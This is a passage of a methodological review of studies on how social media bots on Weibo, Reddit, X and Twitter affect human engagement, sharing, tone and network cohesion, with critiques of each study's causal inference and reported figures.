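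The bot might also have been more likely to reach posts that people already liked, so the researchers looked separately at posts it reached within 30 seconds, before many humans could have reacted. They still found about 10% more likes.

They also used instrumental variables. One was the number of other posts tagging the bot within about a minute of the user's own. When many people ask at once, each is less likely to get an answer, and strangers' requests should not otherwise affect how a user's friends react. Competing requests did lower the chance of a comment, but a hundred of them lowered it by only about four percentage points. The resulting estimates were positive but implausibly large. They imply that one comment from the bot multiplies likes about fiftyfold, compared with the 11% increase in the simpler analysis. When an instrument barely changes exposure, even a small flaw in it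 produces a large error, so these estimates support the direction of the effect at most.

The online experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned 348 active Weibo users to see posts with no comment, a human comment or a comment from the bot, and asked how likely they would be to like or comment on the post. According to Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025), both kinds of comment increased engagement, with no significant difference between them. Unlike Lu's experiment, this one included an extra human comment for comparison, and most of the effect seems to come from having any comment. With a little over 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between human and bot comments.

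To measure the effect on the people who wrote the posts, Gao and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in posting between users who received a comment from the bot and users who did not. Those who received one wrote more posts related to the bot afterwards but did not post more overall, so these posts presumably replaced others. Weibo would count this as a failure because it had hoped for more activity. The result is more interesting for political bots, since a campaign needs people to talk about its subject and has little reason to care whether they post more in total.

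The novelty of a talking bot probably explains part of the effect. Between February 1 and March 13, 2024, the increase in likes was only about 7%, although the increase in comments persisted.

None of these figures measures reposts, and everyone in the main sample had invited the bot to respond, whereas political bots usually engage people uninvited. CommentRobot's uninvited comments would be a closer parallel. If Weibo picks the posts for those comments at random, as *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* describes, comparing them with posts it passed over would be simpler and more convincing than using any instrumental variable.

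### Moderators and votes on Reddit

Most bots on Reddit belong to users and moderators rather than to the company. Safadi, Lalor and Berente (2024) analysed almost 70 million posts there and distinguished what they call reflexive bots, which ordinary members set up, from supervisory bots, such as AutoModerator, which moderators use to run a community.

Where reflexive bots were more active, people were less likely to reply to those who had replied to them (direct reciprocity) but more likely to reply to someone else after receiving a reply (generalized reciprocity). Supervisory bots reduced preferential attachment, the tendency to engage with members who already get the most attention. Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection* sums up the effect of bots as more activity on the site but less interaction between members.

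These are changes in whom people talk to, which could affect what spreads, but Safadi and colleagues did not test whether it did. Their method, panel vector autoregression, predicts each measure from earlier values of that measure and of the others. They found that a change in bot activity tends to precede a change in human conversation. But no outside event determined which communities got bots. A fast-growing community might acquire bots first and lose its close-knit exchanges later for unrelated reasons, and the method can only partly account for that.

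Voting bots pose a different problem because Reddit does not reveal who voted for what. Tim Weninger, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, avoided it by supplying the votes himself. *Your (social media) votes matter* (Sieff, 2017) describes how he followed 93,019 new posts over five months and randomly gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote. On average, upvoted posts ended up with scores about 11% higher than posts he left alone, and downvoted posts with scores about 5% lower.

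Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a natural experiment. It tested a single vote, the smallest intervention a vote bot could make. The mechanism is uncertain because an early upvote both signals approval and moves a post up the page, where more people see it. The outcome was other people's votes, which are closer to likes than to reposts.

### Data access and country labels on X

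Twitter's changes to data access could also serve as a natural experiment, but their effects would be hard to isolate. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in 2023 it began charging for the data service on which many bots ran. In principle, the charge should have reduced the number of bots without affecting human users. But operators can avoid it by having software control the ordinary website or app, so it probably affected openly automated accounts, such as feeds of weather alerts, more than covert ones. In the same months, Twitter introduced paid verification, dismissed much of its staff and let many banned users return, any of which could have changed what people shared. The charge also made it more expensive for researchers to collect the tweets they would need for a before-and-after comparison.

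The country labels that X introduced in November 2025 are a cleaner natural experiment. A new section of each profile, "About this account", shows the country or region where the account seems to operate, based on its internet addresses. Axios (2025) reported that X soon withdrew its information on where accounts had been created, and that Nikita Bier, its head of product, admitted that the data on older accounts was unreliable. Travel and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, also caused errors. Some influential right-wing American accounts turned out to be abroad, but Fortune (2025) noted that there was no evidence linking them to foreign governments.

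Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, compared 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but had a foreign label with 4,100 whose claim matched their label. They collected 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies from seven weeks before X launched the labels to fourteen weeks after. The two groups' activity moved in parallel before the launch, but afterwards the activity of the accounts with foreign labels fell by 13.1% relative to the others.

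The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for accounts in Asia, with no detectable change for those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues think this is because an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia, so fewer of the European accounts were misleading people about their location. X had also suspended 125 of the accounts with foreign labels, compared with 14 of the others. The dates of the suspensions are unknown, but if the suspended accounts were about as active as the rest, the suspensions could explain at most about three of the 13.1 points.

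The human audience changed its behavior much less. Reposts and replies per post changed by −1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.7% to +4.6%. Total reposts and replies to the accounts fell by 14.2%, almost entirely because the accounts posted less. People passed on less of this material when there was less of it, which is some evidence that the supply of posts from disguised accounts matters. It doesn't show that people shared less overall, since they could have reposted something else. Many of the accounts already had small audiences, and the per-post estimate excludes 2,196 accounts whose posts received no reposts or replies.

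Engagement per post could also have stayed steady because two changes cancelled out. If operators stopped publishing their weakest posts, average engagement would rise, while greater wariness among readers would lower it. Chuai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They suggest that hardly anyone saw the labels because X displays them on profile pages and people repost without opening the author's profile.

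In 2022, Weibo began showing users' locations beside what they write. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) tracked posts and their comments from April 18 to May 9 of that year, recording them every five minutes during a post's first day. The labels did not discourage critics abroad, but they increased hostility between users from different regions. More visible labels can evidently affect how people treat one another, sometimes in ways a platform would not want.

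X's labels show where an account operates, not whether it is automated. Before the labels launched, the accounts that later received foreign labels posted more about cryptocurrency, more scams and more misleading content than other accounts, but they leaned neither left nor right. Many may be run by human scammers. The results therefore apply to disguised accounts in general, and only by extension to bots.

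## Users tracked before and after contact with bots

Few platforms remove or launch bots on a known date, so most researchers who study real bots compare what people posted before and after nearby bots became more active, or before and after a user first replied to a bot. Four studies of Twitter did this, over periods of ten minutes to two years. All four found differences in human behaviour associated with bot contact, but in each case something other than the bots could have caused them.

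### Minutes and hours after a bot tweets

Gorodnichenko and colleagues collected tweets from about 30 days before and after both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. They kept only tweets that contained a keyword or slogan from one side and none from the other, which left 2.7 million tweets about Brexit and 7.2 million about the US election. In the Brexit data, their rules labelled 850 of nearly 588,000 accounts as bots, and those 850 accounts wrote 12.4% of the tweets.

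They then counted how many tweets humans and bots on each side posted in every ten-minute interval. For human supporters of side X, whose opponents support side Y, the model is

ln Hˣ(t+h) = Σ aₖ ln Bˣ(t−k) + Σ bₖ ln Bʸ(t−k) + Σ cₖ ln Hˣ(t−k) + Σ dₖ ln Hʸ(t−k) + day + hour of week + error

- Hˣ(t) and Hʸ(t) are the numbers of tweets by human supporters of X and Y in interval t.
- Bˣ(t) and Bʸ(t) are the numbers of tweets by bots on each side.
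- k counts intervals back in time, up to 24, which is four hours.
- h counts intervals ahead. The researchers fitted the equation separately for each h, from zero upwards.
- a₀ is the percentage change in human tweets, h intervals later, that goes with a 1% change in tweets by bots on the same side. b₀ is the equivalent for bots on the other side.

The sums start at k = 0 for bots and at k = 1 for humans. This builds in the assumption, tested with the football matches, that only humans react within ten minutes.

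To express the result in tweets, the researchers multiplied a₀ by the average ratio of human tweets to bot tweets. Humans wrote about seven tweets for every bot tweet in the Brexit data as a whole. At that ratio, if human tweets rise by just under 3% when bot tweets rise by 10%, the model's estimate is two extra human tweets for each extra bot tweet.

Each extra tweet by a Leave bot went with almost two more tweets by human Leave supporters in the same ten minutes. For Remain bots and Remain supporters, the figure was about 0.7. Leave supporters reacted weakly to Remain bots, and Remain supporters hardly reacted to Leave bots. Within two to four hours, Leave supporters responded about equally to both kinds of bot. The US data showed the same pattern for Trump and Clinton supporters. Even if these results are taken at face value, the bots mostly prompted people to repeat, for an hour or two,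 what they already believed.

The strongest objection is that reactive bots, such as one that reposts everything tagged #voteleave, would produce the same pattern without influencing anyone. Gorodnichenko and colleagues assume in their model that bots don't react within ten minutes, but their data show that some do. In the first ten minutes after popular tweets by humans, every ten tweets received about 40 reposts from humans and two from bots. The researchers conclude that humans had little effect on bots. But only one account in about 690 was a bot, so per account, bots reposted those tweets about 35 times as often as humans did.

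The researchers tested whether news stories were prompting activity from bots and people at the same time. They controlled for the number of relevant articles that six British outlets or 50 American ones published in each interval, and the estimates barely changed. That test would still miss a remark in a televised debate that prompted both groups to react before any outlet had published an article.

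Some of the "human" response may also have come from bots. The researchers report that their labels agreed with Botometer's for 90% of accounts in the Brexit data. Since their rules labelled only about 0.14% of accounts as bots, nearly all the mismatches must be accounts that Botometer classed as bots and the rules classed as human. If Botometer was right about even a modest share of those, quieter bots may have posted some of the extra tweets. The labels for each side are also rough. The word "leave" counts as a Leave keyword, so a person who wrote that the Leave campaign was lying could count as a Leave supporter.

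The same data also include reposts, which are closer to the question of sharing. In a 2018 working paper, Gorodnichenko and colleagues reported that humans reposted other humans' tweets much more than bots' tweets. In the 2021 article, they describe the difference as slight. Both comparisons cover only tweets with more than five reposts, although the average tweet received 0.5 reposts in the Brexit data and 0.3 in the US data. They therefore exclude the many bot tweets that hardly anyone reposted, and can't show how often a typical bot tweet was reposted.

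The 2021 article also looks for users who tweeted for one side, reposted a bot from the other, and then tweeted for that other side. About 10% of 5,325 active users in the Brexit data and about 6% of 14,124 in the US data did this at least once. Without a count of users who switched after reposting a human, or after reposting nobody, these percentages can't show that the bots changed anyone's mind.

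### From tweets to votes

In the working paper, Gorodnichenko and colleagues also estimated how many votes the bots might have moved, starting with a comparison of regions. Where the Leave share of human tweets on the day before the referendum was one percentage point higher, the Leave share of the vote was about 0.85 points higher. Across US states, the equivalent figure for Trump was 0.59 points.

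They then used their model to estimate what humans would have tweeted without the bots' unexpected bursts of activity. The Leave share of human tweets on the eve of the vote was 62.76%, compared with an estimated 60.69% without the bursts. Multiplying the 2.07-point difference by 0.85 gives 1.76 percentage points of the vote.

For the US election, the same steps give 3.23 points, but in Clinton's favour. In the model, Trump's share of human tweets would have been 53.89% without the bots, compared with an actual 48.42%, because bots contributed to a surge in tweets for Clinton just before the vote. Taken literally, the calculation implies that bots reduced Trump's vote.

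The researchers wrote that the bots' effect on the referendum could have been large enough to influence the outcome. But Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, and subtracting 1.76 points still leaves a majority of 50.1%.

The larger problem is inferring an effect on votes from tweets. Regions with many Leave tweets had many Leave votes because both reflect how many people there wanted to leave. If a bot prompts a committed Leave supporter in Yorkshire to tweet twice instead of once, Yorkshire's share of Leave tweets rises, but its vote stays the same. The regional comparison therefore doesn't show how an extra tweet affects an election.

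In the 2021 article, Gorodnichenko and colleagues dropped the calculation from the main text and made more cautious claims. The 2018 abstract ends with the suggestion that bots could have contributed to the vote outcomes, and the 2021 abstract with the suggestion that they could increase polarization. The team disclaims causality in the usual sense and relies on Granger causality, a weaker notion under which one series "causes" another if it helps to predict it, as barometer readings help to predict storms without producing them. They recommend that researchers and platforms run randomized trials together.

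### Posting that rose before the first contact

Babutsidze and Vincileoni (2022), in *Behavioral changes associated with interacting with bots on Twitter*, followed individual users for years, so they could check whether particular people changed, which minute-by-minute totals can't show. They started from the list of 2,752 accounts that Twitter gave to the US Congress and that became public in November 2017. They call these accounts bots, although people working for Russia's Internet Research Agency ran many of them. They picked the 50 accounts on the list that the largest number of verified users had mentioned.

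Babutsidze and Vincileoni counted a user as having contacted an account if the user wrote a post or comment that included the account's name. They kept users in identifiable US states who had contacted exactly one account on the list, and removed verified users and anyone Botometer rated at least 10% likely to be automated. That left 54,106 people and 702 million of their tweets, posted up to the end of 2020. About 69% of these people made contact only once. For 58%, the account was @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, so the results depend heavily on one unusually popular account.

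The model compares each user's posting with a baseline of everything that user posted more than two years before first contact. For each month from two years before contact to two years after, it estimates a typical user's posting as a multiple of this baseline. It adjusts for how long the user had been on Twitter and for the month of the year.

| Month, relative to first contact | Tweets, as a multiple of the baseline |
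|---|---|
| 12 months before | 0.97 |
| 6 months before | 1.21 |
| Month of first contact | 3.07 |
| 1 month after | 2.72 |
| 3 months after | 2.10 |
| 6 months after | 1.70 |
| 12 months after | 1.37 |
| 24 months after | 1.10 |

In the month of first contact, users posted three times as much as before. Their tweets had twice as many words, mentioned twice as many other accounts and attracted nearly four times as many likes, reposts and comments. After 14 months, posting was again statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. But it had started to rise about six months before first contact, and a single reply to @TEN_GOP could not have caused that early rise.

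Babutsidze and Vincileoni offer two explanations for the early rise. The first is that the accounts influenced people before those people replied to them. A user's friends might have been reposting @TEN_GOP since the spring, and its posts might have drawn the user into political arguments before the user first replied to it in the autumn. In that case, the bots caused the rise, through exposure that began before the first visible reply.

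The second is that the users became more active for their own reasons. Someone who grows interested in an election tweets about it more, follows more political accounts and eventually comes across one of the most popular ones. In that case, the accounts caused none of the rise in activity, and the rise led to the contact.

The two authors say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, but they argue that the second can't account for the whole pattern. Users first made contact in many different months, mostly between February 2016 and March 2017, yet posting peaks sharply in each user's own month of contact. This rules out a single event that made everyone post more at the same moment, but not a statistical effect that comes from how contact is defined.

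A user makes contact by writing a tweet, so a month with many tweets offers many chances to make contact. Suppose that each tweet has the same small chance of naming the account. If a user writes m tweets in an average month, with variance v, the expected number in the month of first contact is

m + v/m

which is larger than m for anyone whose output varies. For example, a user writes 100 tweets in nine months out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth, an average of 190. More than half of all the user's tweets fall in the busy month, so first contact will probably fall there too. The expected number of tweets in the contact month is 574, three times the average, even though the account has had no effect at all. If busy spells last several months, posting will also rise in the months before contact.

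However, busy spells alone don't fully explain the table. If they arose at random, posting should rise before contact about as quickly as it falls afterwards. But posting was 21% above the baseline six months before contact and 70% above it six months after. The accounts may have had some lasting effect, or the political calendar may explain the difference. The model adjusts for the month of the year but not for the year, and for most users the months after contact included the end of the 2016 campaign or the start of Trump's presidency.

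These estimates fit poorly with the paper's description of the sample's average output as stable, with only a slight, sustained increase around the election. If first contacts were spread evenly over the 14 months to March 2017, the estimates imply that the average user was posting nearly twice as much as normal by the end of that period. Babutsidze and Vincileoni don't explain the difference.

A comparison group of people who never contacted the accounts, but who became just as interested in politics in 2016, would have helped to separate the explanations. The researchers considered matching but saw no clear way to find such people, and they name it as a next step. They also had no data on what users reposted, so the study measures how much people wrote and provides little evidence of what they passed on, apart from a less distinct rise in the use of links and hashtags.

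Morales thinks Maduro's bots silenced critics. If the accounts in this study silenced anyone, the sample leaves those people out too, because they would never have replied to @TEN_GOP, as Babutsidze and Vincileoni acknowledge. The sample also excludes users who contacted two or more of the listed accounts, who were probably the most exposed.

### Tone and activity among climate activists

*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) did include a comparison group. The researchers collected 201,010 tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement known for disruptive protests, from November 18 to December 10, 2019. They counted an account as a bot if it scored above a cutoff on Botometer and at least one of their own classifiers also flagged it. By that definition, 44,121 of the 93,499 accounts (47%) were bots.

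Like Gorodnichenko and colleagues, they first asked whether tweeting by bots predicts tweeting by people shortly afterwards. They examined four bursts of activity, using a model that predicts each group's tweeting from both groups' recent tweets and adjusts for reposts of major news outlets. Bot activity predicted human activity in three of the four. The estimated coefficients ranged from −0.14 in a discussion of protests at a football game to 57.89 in one about disruptive protest. These estimates vary too much between topics to give much idea of what another burst would look like.

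For the main analysis, the researchers matched each user who had replied to or quoted a bot with similar users who had not, based on ten traits from their public profiles, such as follower count, tweet count and how fast both were growing. The final sample had 303 users with contact and 184 without. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed from the 30 days before first contact to the 30 days after.

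After contact, users' tweets about the protests became more negative in tone than those of the comparison group, whatever kind of bot they had replied to. Users who had contacted astroturf bots, which pose as ordinary supporters of a political cause, also tweeted more about the protests afterwards, with roughly one extra tweet for every two encounters. Users who had contacted other kinds, such as spammers or fake followers, tweeted less.

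Li and colleagues also used ChatGPT to classify each user's attitude to the movement before and after contact. Tone fell most among neutral users and also fell among supporters, but did not change significantly among opponents. Support for the movement itself stayed about the same. Among users who had contacted a bot, 9% moved towards neutrality and 7% switched sides, compared with 10% and 6% of the matched users.

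The change in tone is compatible with the lack of change in support, because the researchers measured tone with a program that scores the emotional charge of words. An activist who grows angrier at the government will score as more negative while remaining just as committed.

It is less clear that the bots caused the change in tone. Users chose to reply, and people reply to strangers on Twitter partly because they are annoyed. Someone who is already irritable will argue with bots and humans alike, and their tweets would be more negative even without bots. Matching users on follower counts and similar traits doesn't account for their mood.

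The check on earlier trends doesn't remove this doubt. Li and colleagues tested whether the two groups were already moving apart before contact and got p = 0.967 for the number of tweets and p = 0.076 for tone. They count both as passes because both are above 0.05. The result for the number of tweets is reassuring, but the result for tone is close to the 0.05 threshold in a sample of fewer than 500 people, and tone is the outcome for which they report the most consistent effect.

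The same choice could explain why different bots seemed to have opposite effects. People who argue with a political account are probably already discussing politics and likely to continue, whereas people who answer a spammer may be less interested in the protests. The researchers counted tweets about the protests without separating reposts from replies, so a user who spent a week arguing would count as more active even if they shared nothing.

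People in the comparison group had probably seen many messages from bots too, since 54% of the messages that humans reposted in the full dataset came from accounts labelled as bots. The researchers studied direct replies because they thought that merely seeing a bot's message was too common to have much effect. Their estimates therefore compare people who replied to a bot with similar people who didn't, rather than with people who had never seen one.

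### Ties among Black Lives Matter supporters

Bots could also weaken a movement without changing anyone's opinion, by loosening the connections between its members. The same three researchers, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, tested this in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), using the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They collected about 2.5 million tweets from the peak of the protests, on June 7 and 8, 2020. They connected two accounts if one had reposted or quoted the other, and kept only the core of the network, where every account was connected to at least two others in the core. They also built networks of the same accounts for May 1 and 2, before Floyd's death, and for September 1 and 2.

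They measured cohesion in two ways. For individuals, they used the clustering coefficient, the proportion of a person's contacts who are also connected to one another:

C = 2e / (k(k − 1))

Here k is the number of human contacts and e is the number of connections among them. For example, a user with four contacts has six possible pairs, and if two are connected, C is one third. The researchers calculated C for 3,291 people who were active in all three periods. They measured bot contact by counting the connections between a person's contacts and bots. They left out the person's own connections with bots so that a decision to engage with bots would not count as exposure.

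The group analysis covered tightly connected communities with at least three human members. It measured the density of ties among the humans, meaning the share of all possible ties that existed, and measured bot contact as the density of ties between the community's humans and its bots.

In both cases, cohesion fell more, or rose less, between June and September where bot contact in June had been higher. Across the whole network, however, average human clustering was 0.029 in June and 0.030 in September, and the density of human ties rose. The two networks are hard to compare directly because the June network contains only tweets about the protests, while the September network covers everything these users posted.

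The table shows how the estimated effect of bot contact changed as the researchers added other factors to the model. The share of variation each model explains is in brackets.

| Factors in the model | Personal networks | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Bot contact only | −0.28 (2.6%) | −0.87 (4.8%) |
| Plus earlier cohesion | −0.03 (68.4%) | −0.89 (4.8%) |
| Plus account traits | −0.04 (68.8%) | −0.71 (6.8%) |
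| Plus support for the movement | −0.03 (68.8%) | −0.69 (7.3%) |

In personal networks, adjusting for earlier cohesion reduces the estimate by 90%. The remaining estimate is barely statistically significant in one of the three fuller models and not significant in the other two. Nearly all of the 68% comes from earlier cohesion, so it is not evidence that bots matter.

That jump to 68% is puzzling. The researchers say they measured earlier cohesion in May, but when they limited the analysis to tweets about Black Lives Matter, the model explained 96% of the variation. Cohesion in early May, before the protests began, could hardly predict so much. June's cohesion could, because the outcome is September's cohesion minus June's, and people with very cohesive networks in June have the most room to fall. If the researchers used the June value, much of the fit comes from June's cohesion being part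 of both the predictor and the outcome.

The result for communities holds up better, as it remains significant after all these adjustments. But bot contact alone explains less than 5% of the differences between communities in how their cohesion changed. The effect may still be real, and small effects can matter in a large movement, but with a share this small, a fairly modest hidden factor could account for the whole result. The correlation between bot contact and loss of cohesion is about 0.22, and an unmeasured trait that correlated at 0.47 with each of them would produce it without any influence from the bots.

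One possible alternative explanation is how the communities formed. Some groups in the June network may consist of strangers who all reposted the same few viral tweets. Viral tweets attract bots, and strangers have little reason to repost one another in September, so these groups would have high bot contact in June and low cohesion later even if the bots had no effect.

Li and colleagues also report that the loss of cohesion is concentrated among supporters of the movement. Their results for personal networks support this, even after a correction for the overlap between people's networks. However, the same model implies that more bot contact went with an increase in cohesion for everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots dissolve ties between people. In communities, the difference between supporters and others is not statistically significant at any of the three cutoffs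 for identifying bots. It is also not significant for personal networks when the analysis is limited to tweets about Black Lives Matter, though that test includes only 714 of the 3,291.

Another weakness of the study is that its bot count depends on the cutoff used to label accounts, although the researchers describe the share of bots as insensitive to it. They labelled 50,982 of the 92,078 accounts in the core as bots, or 55%. Raising the cutoff from 0.65 to 0.75 lowers the share to 42%, about 12,000 fewer accounts, and reduces the unadjusted estimate of the effect of bot contact in communities by about a third.

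The published counts don't quite add up. The 50,982 bots and 27,221 humans make 78,203 accounts, 13,875 short of the total of 92,078. The missing accounts are presumably those labeled "unknown" because their scores fell between 0.5 and 0.65, although the paper doesn't give the size of that group. Without them, bots make up 65% of the labeled accounts. In the supplement, the June network has 103,050 accounts instead of 92,078, with 53,327 active bots and 32,943 active humans. The main text's average of about 6.4 connections per account matches this second network, while the first would give 8.1. The number of communities is 677, 657 or 642, depending on the page, and the main regressions use 642. None of these discrepancies would reverse the findings, but they make it hard to tell exactly which accounts the results describe.

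Wrong labels can distort the results unusually badly in this design. The researchers measure cohesion only among accounts labelled human, so when the classifier mistakes a prolific activist for a bot, they leave that person's ties out of the movement and count them as bot contact. The people the activist had brought together would then look like a poorly connected group with many bots around it.

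The data contain a hint that this happened. Accounts labelled as bots were more likely than humans to still be active in September (69% versus 60%). Among reposts about Black Lives Matter, the figures were 12% and 5%. Some real bots may post about a cause for months, but so do committed human supporters like Nina Tomasieski, whose account Twitter repeatedly flagged.

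## Retweet networks and simulations

Researchers who can't compare how people behave with and without bots can still try to estimate the difference. Some use records of who reposted whom to work out how much sharing went through bots. Others write a rule for how people influence one another, run it on a simulated population and then add bots. The resulting figures look more exact than they are because they depend on an assumption about how strongly a bot affects a person, which is what the experiments try to measure.

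### How researchers rebuild a cascade

A tweet and all its reposts form a cascade. Suppose a bot posts a slogan and Ana reposts it. Ben, who follows Ana but not the bot, sees her repost and reposts it too. Twitter's data linked every repost to the original tweet, so both Ana and Ben appear to have reposted directly from the bot. The cascade looks like a star with the bot in the middle, and the data don't show that Ben got the slogan from Ana.

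Researchers therefore have to guess the missing links. If each repost could have come from any earlier tweet in the cascade, five tweets allow 24 histories and ten tweets allow 362,880. Lists of who follows whom narrow the choice. *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades* (Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) analyses cascades in which each repost is linked to the followed account that shared the tweet most recently. That rule would correctly link Ben to Ana.

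Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *#DEBATENIGHT*, studied 1.5 million users with a method that needs no follower lists. They estimated the chance that tweet j was a repost of an earlier tweet i as

pᵢⱼ = mᵢe^(−r(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / Σₖ mₖe^(−r(tⱼ − tₖ))

- mᵢ is the number of followers of the account that posted tweet i.
- tⱼ − tᵢ is the time between the two tweets.
- r sets how quickly people lose interest in a tweet as it ages.
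- The sum covers every tweet k that came before j.

If the bot has 100 followers, Ana has 10,000 and they posted at almost the same time, the formula gives a 99% chance that Ben got the slogan from Ana, even if he had never heard of her.

The researchers then scored each account's influence by adding up the routes from its tweet to every later repost. The bot can reach Ben directly or through Ana, so its influence over him is p₁₃² + p₂₃², where tweets 1, 2 and 3 belong to the bot, Ana and Ben. The slogan came from the bot either way, so the bot's influence should be 1. Because the formula squares the probabilities, it gives 0.98, and only 0.5 if Ana and the bot have equally many followers. The score is therefore higher for cascades in which one account has a much bigger audience than the others. It still ranked accounts well in a test on 1,000 simulated users whose true influence the researchers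 knew, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Neither method can recover the people who saw a tweet and ignored it.

### Early bots and deleted bots

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, connected each retweeter directly to the original poster, as Twitter's data did. They collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 websites with a record of publishing false or unreliable stories. Botometer labelled 33% of the most active accounts as bots, compared with 6% of a random sample of accounts that had posted such links.

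The researchers also looked at the first hour after someone tweeted each of the 1,000 most viral articles. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds. The researchers suggest that this early push puts an article in front of many people and so makes it more likely to go viral.

However, software is faster than people. If a website's own account automatically tweets each new article, a bot will share it within seconds, whether or not the article spreads. The analysis also covers only successful articles, while most articles in the data went unnoticed. If bots posted the unnoticed articles just as quickly, their speed does not explain the successes.

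Across articles, human tweets rose more than proportionally with bot tweets, and Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that bots amplify sharing by people. The pattern could also arise because sensational headlines attract both bots and people.

To estimate how much the spread of low-credibility articles depended on bots, researchers built a network of 227,363 accounts that had reposted one another's links to these articles before the 2016 election. They removed accounts one at a time and counted the reposts and distinct articles that remained. Removing the most-reposted accounts, which were mostly not bots, had the largest effect. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores reduced the number of articles second most, and it also worked well for reposts once about 10% of accounts were gone. They conclude that disconnecting a small percentage of likely bots could virtually eliminate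 these links.

Ten percent of this network is about 22,700 accounts. If 6% of the network's accounts were bots, as in the random sample, thousands of the removed accounts had scores that Botometer would classify as human.

A more basic problem is that the calculation counts every repost of a deleted account as sharing that would not have happened without it. Suppose 50 people repost a bot's link, and 20 of them also follow a human who posted the same link. Deleting the bot removes all 50 reposts from the calculation, but some of those 20 people would probably have shared the link anyway.

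The method can also make bots look less important than they are. Suppose a human posts a link, a bot reposts it, and 40 of the bot's followers repost it from the bot. Twitter credits all 40 reposts to the human, so deleting the bot from the network removes only its own repost.

Simulations that remove bots by subtracting their reposts can only show a fall in sharing. When Twitter removed the bots that reposted Nicolás Maduro, the number of tweets mentioning him rose by about a third, according to Morales's estimate, which such a simulation could not have predicted.

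### True and false news

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) seems to contradict this picture. It covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, all about claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. False claims spread further and faster than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. People were also 70% more likely to repost a false claim than a true one.

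The researchers ran the analysis first without the accounts that a bot detector flagged, then with them. Bots sped up true and false news by roughly the same amount, and false news still spread further without them. The result held when they used a second detector, changed the cutoff, or dropped every cascade that a bot had started. Deb Roy, one of the researchers, told Mother Jones that he was "somewhat surprised to see bots didn't play a starring role". Filippo Menczer, who worked on Shao's study, warned in the same article against underestimating bots.

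The two studies are compatible because Vosoughi and colleagues measured the gap between the spread of true and false stories, while Shao and colleagues were interested in how much bots add to the spread of false ones. Suppose that, without bots, a true story gets 100 reposts and a false one gets 170. If bots raise both by half, the totals become 150 and 255. The false story still gets 1.7 times as many reposts as the true one, so bots do not explain the gap, but they account for 85 of the false story's reposts.

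Shao's team points to two other differences. First, most of the articles in their data had never been fact-checked, while Vosoughi's main sample contained only fact-checked claims. This probably matters less than it seems, because Vosoughi's team also had students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and false claims spread further in those cascades too. Second, a bot can repost a link that a human posted first. Removing the bot from the data removes its repost but leaves in the people who saw the link because of it, so Vosoughi's method would miss that effect.

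The studies seem to disagree on whether bots favour falsehood. Shao's team found the disproportionate rise in human tweets for unreliable articles but not for fact-checks. But fact-checks are a poor stand-in for true news, and the team says the role of bots in spreading legitimate news needs more research.

### Bots compared with other accounts

Rizoiu and colleagues applied their influence score to 6.5 million tweets from the two hours around the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, on September 26, 2016. The average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human.

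A small number of accounts probably produced much of that difference. The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but the median bot had 190 followers and the median human 253. Follower counts enter the formula directly, so a few very popular accounts can raise the average a lot. Some of these accounts may not have been bots, since the researchers note that detectors often flag accounts that teams of people run for organisations. The comparison also leaves out about 60% of users, mostly because their bot scores fell between the cutoffs for humans and bots.

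The score is an average per tweet, so it does not measure the bots' total influence. The human group had about 28 times as many accounts as the bot group. If accounts in both groups had tweeted equally often, the bots' combined influence would have been about 9% of the humans'. The bots tweeted more often, so the true figure was higher, but Rizoiu and colleagues leave the total effect to future work.

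*A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (Bulat and Hilbert, 2024) cites a 2021 study by González-Bailón and De Domenico, which found that bots were less central than verified accounts in Twitter discussions of contentious political events. An earlier study of the 2017 Catalan referendum, *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), had given bots a central role. Both findings can be right, because a bot can be more prominent than the typical user but far less prominent than a politician or broadcaster.

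Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media*, studied more than 4,000 Twitter users with a position on one of seven topics. They identified the accounts that best predicted each user's position and checked which of them were bots. Users interacted far less with bots than with influential accounts. Bots were more closely linked to users' positions through the accounts that users followed than through reposts, likes or mentions. This link is weak evidence of influence, because it would also appear if users chose to follow accounts they already agreed with (homophily).

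Studies also disagree on whether people repost bots as readily as they repost other people. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, report that people reposted bots and humans at about the same rate during the 2016 US election. Shao's team found much the same for unreliable articles. But Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, examined six events in the United States, France and Hungary and found that people reposted humans more readily than bots. None of these studies could count how often users had seen each kind of account. Someone who gives half of their reposts to bots has no preference if bots fill half of their feed, but a strong preference for bots if they fill only a tenth of it.

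Di Marco's team studied Twitter during the 2019 UK general election and compared the influence of coordinated accounts, which may be bots or people, with the most they could have had. They defined influence as the number of ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account. They wrote an algorithm to find the most influential placement of these accounts in each of 4,119 cascades with at least 15 users and at least one coordinated account.

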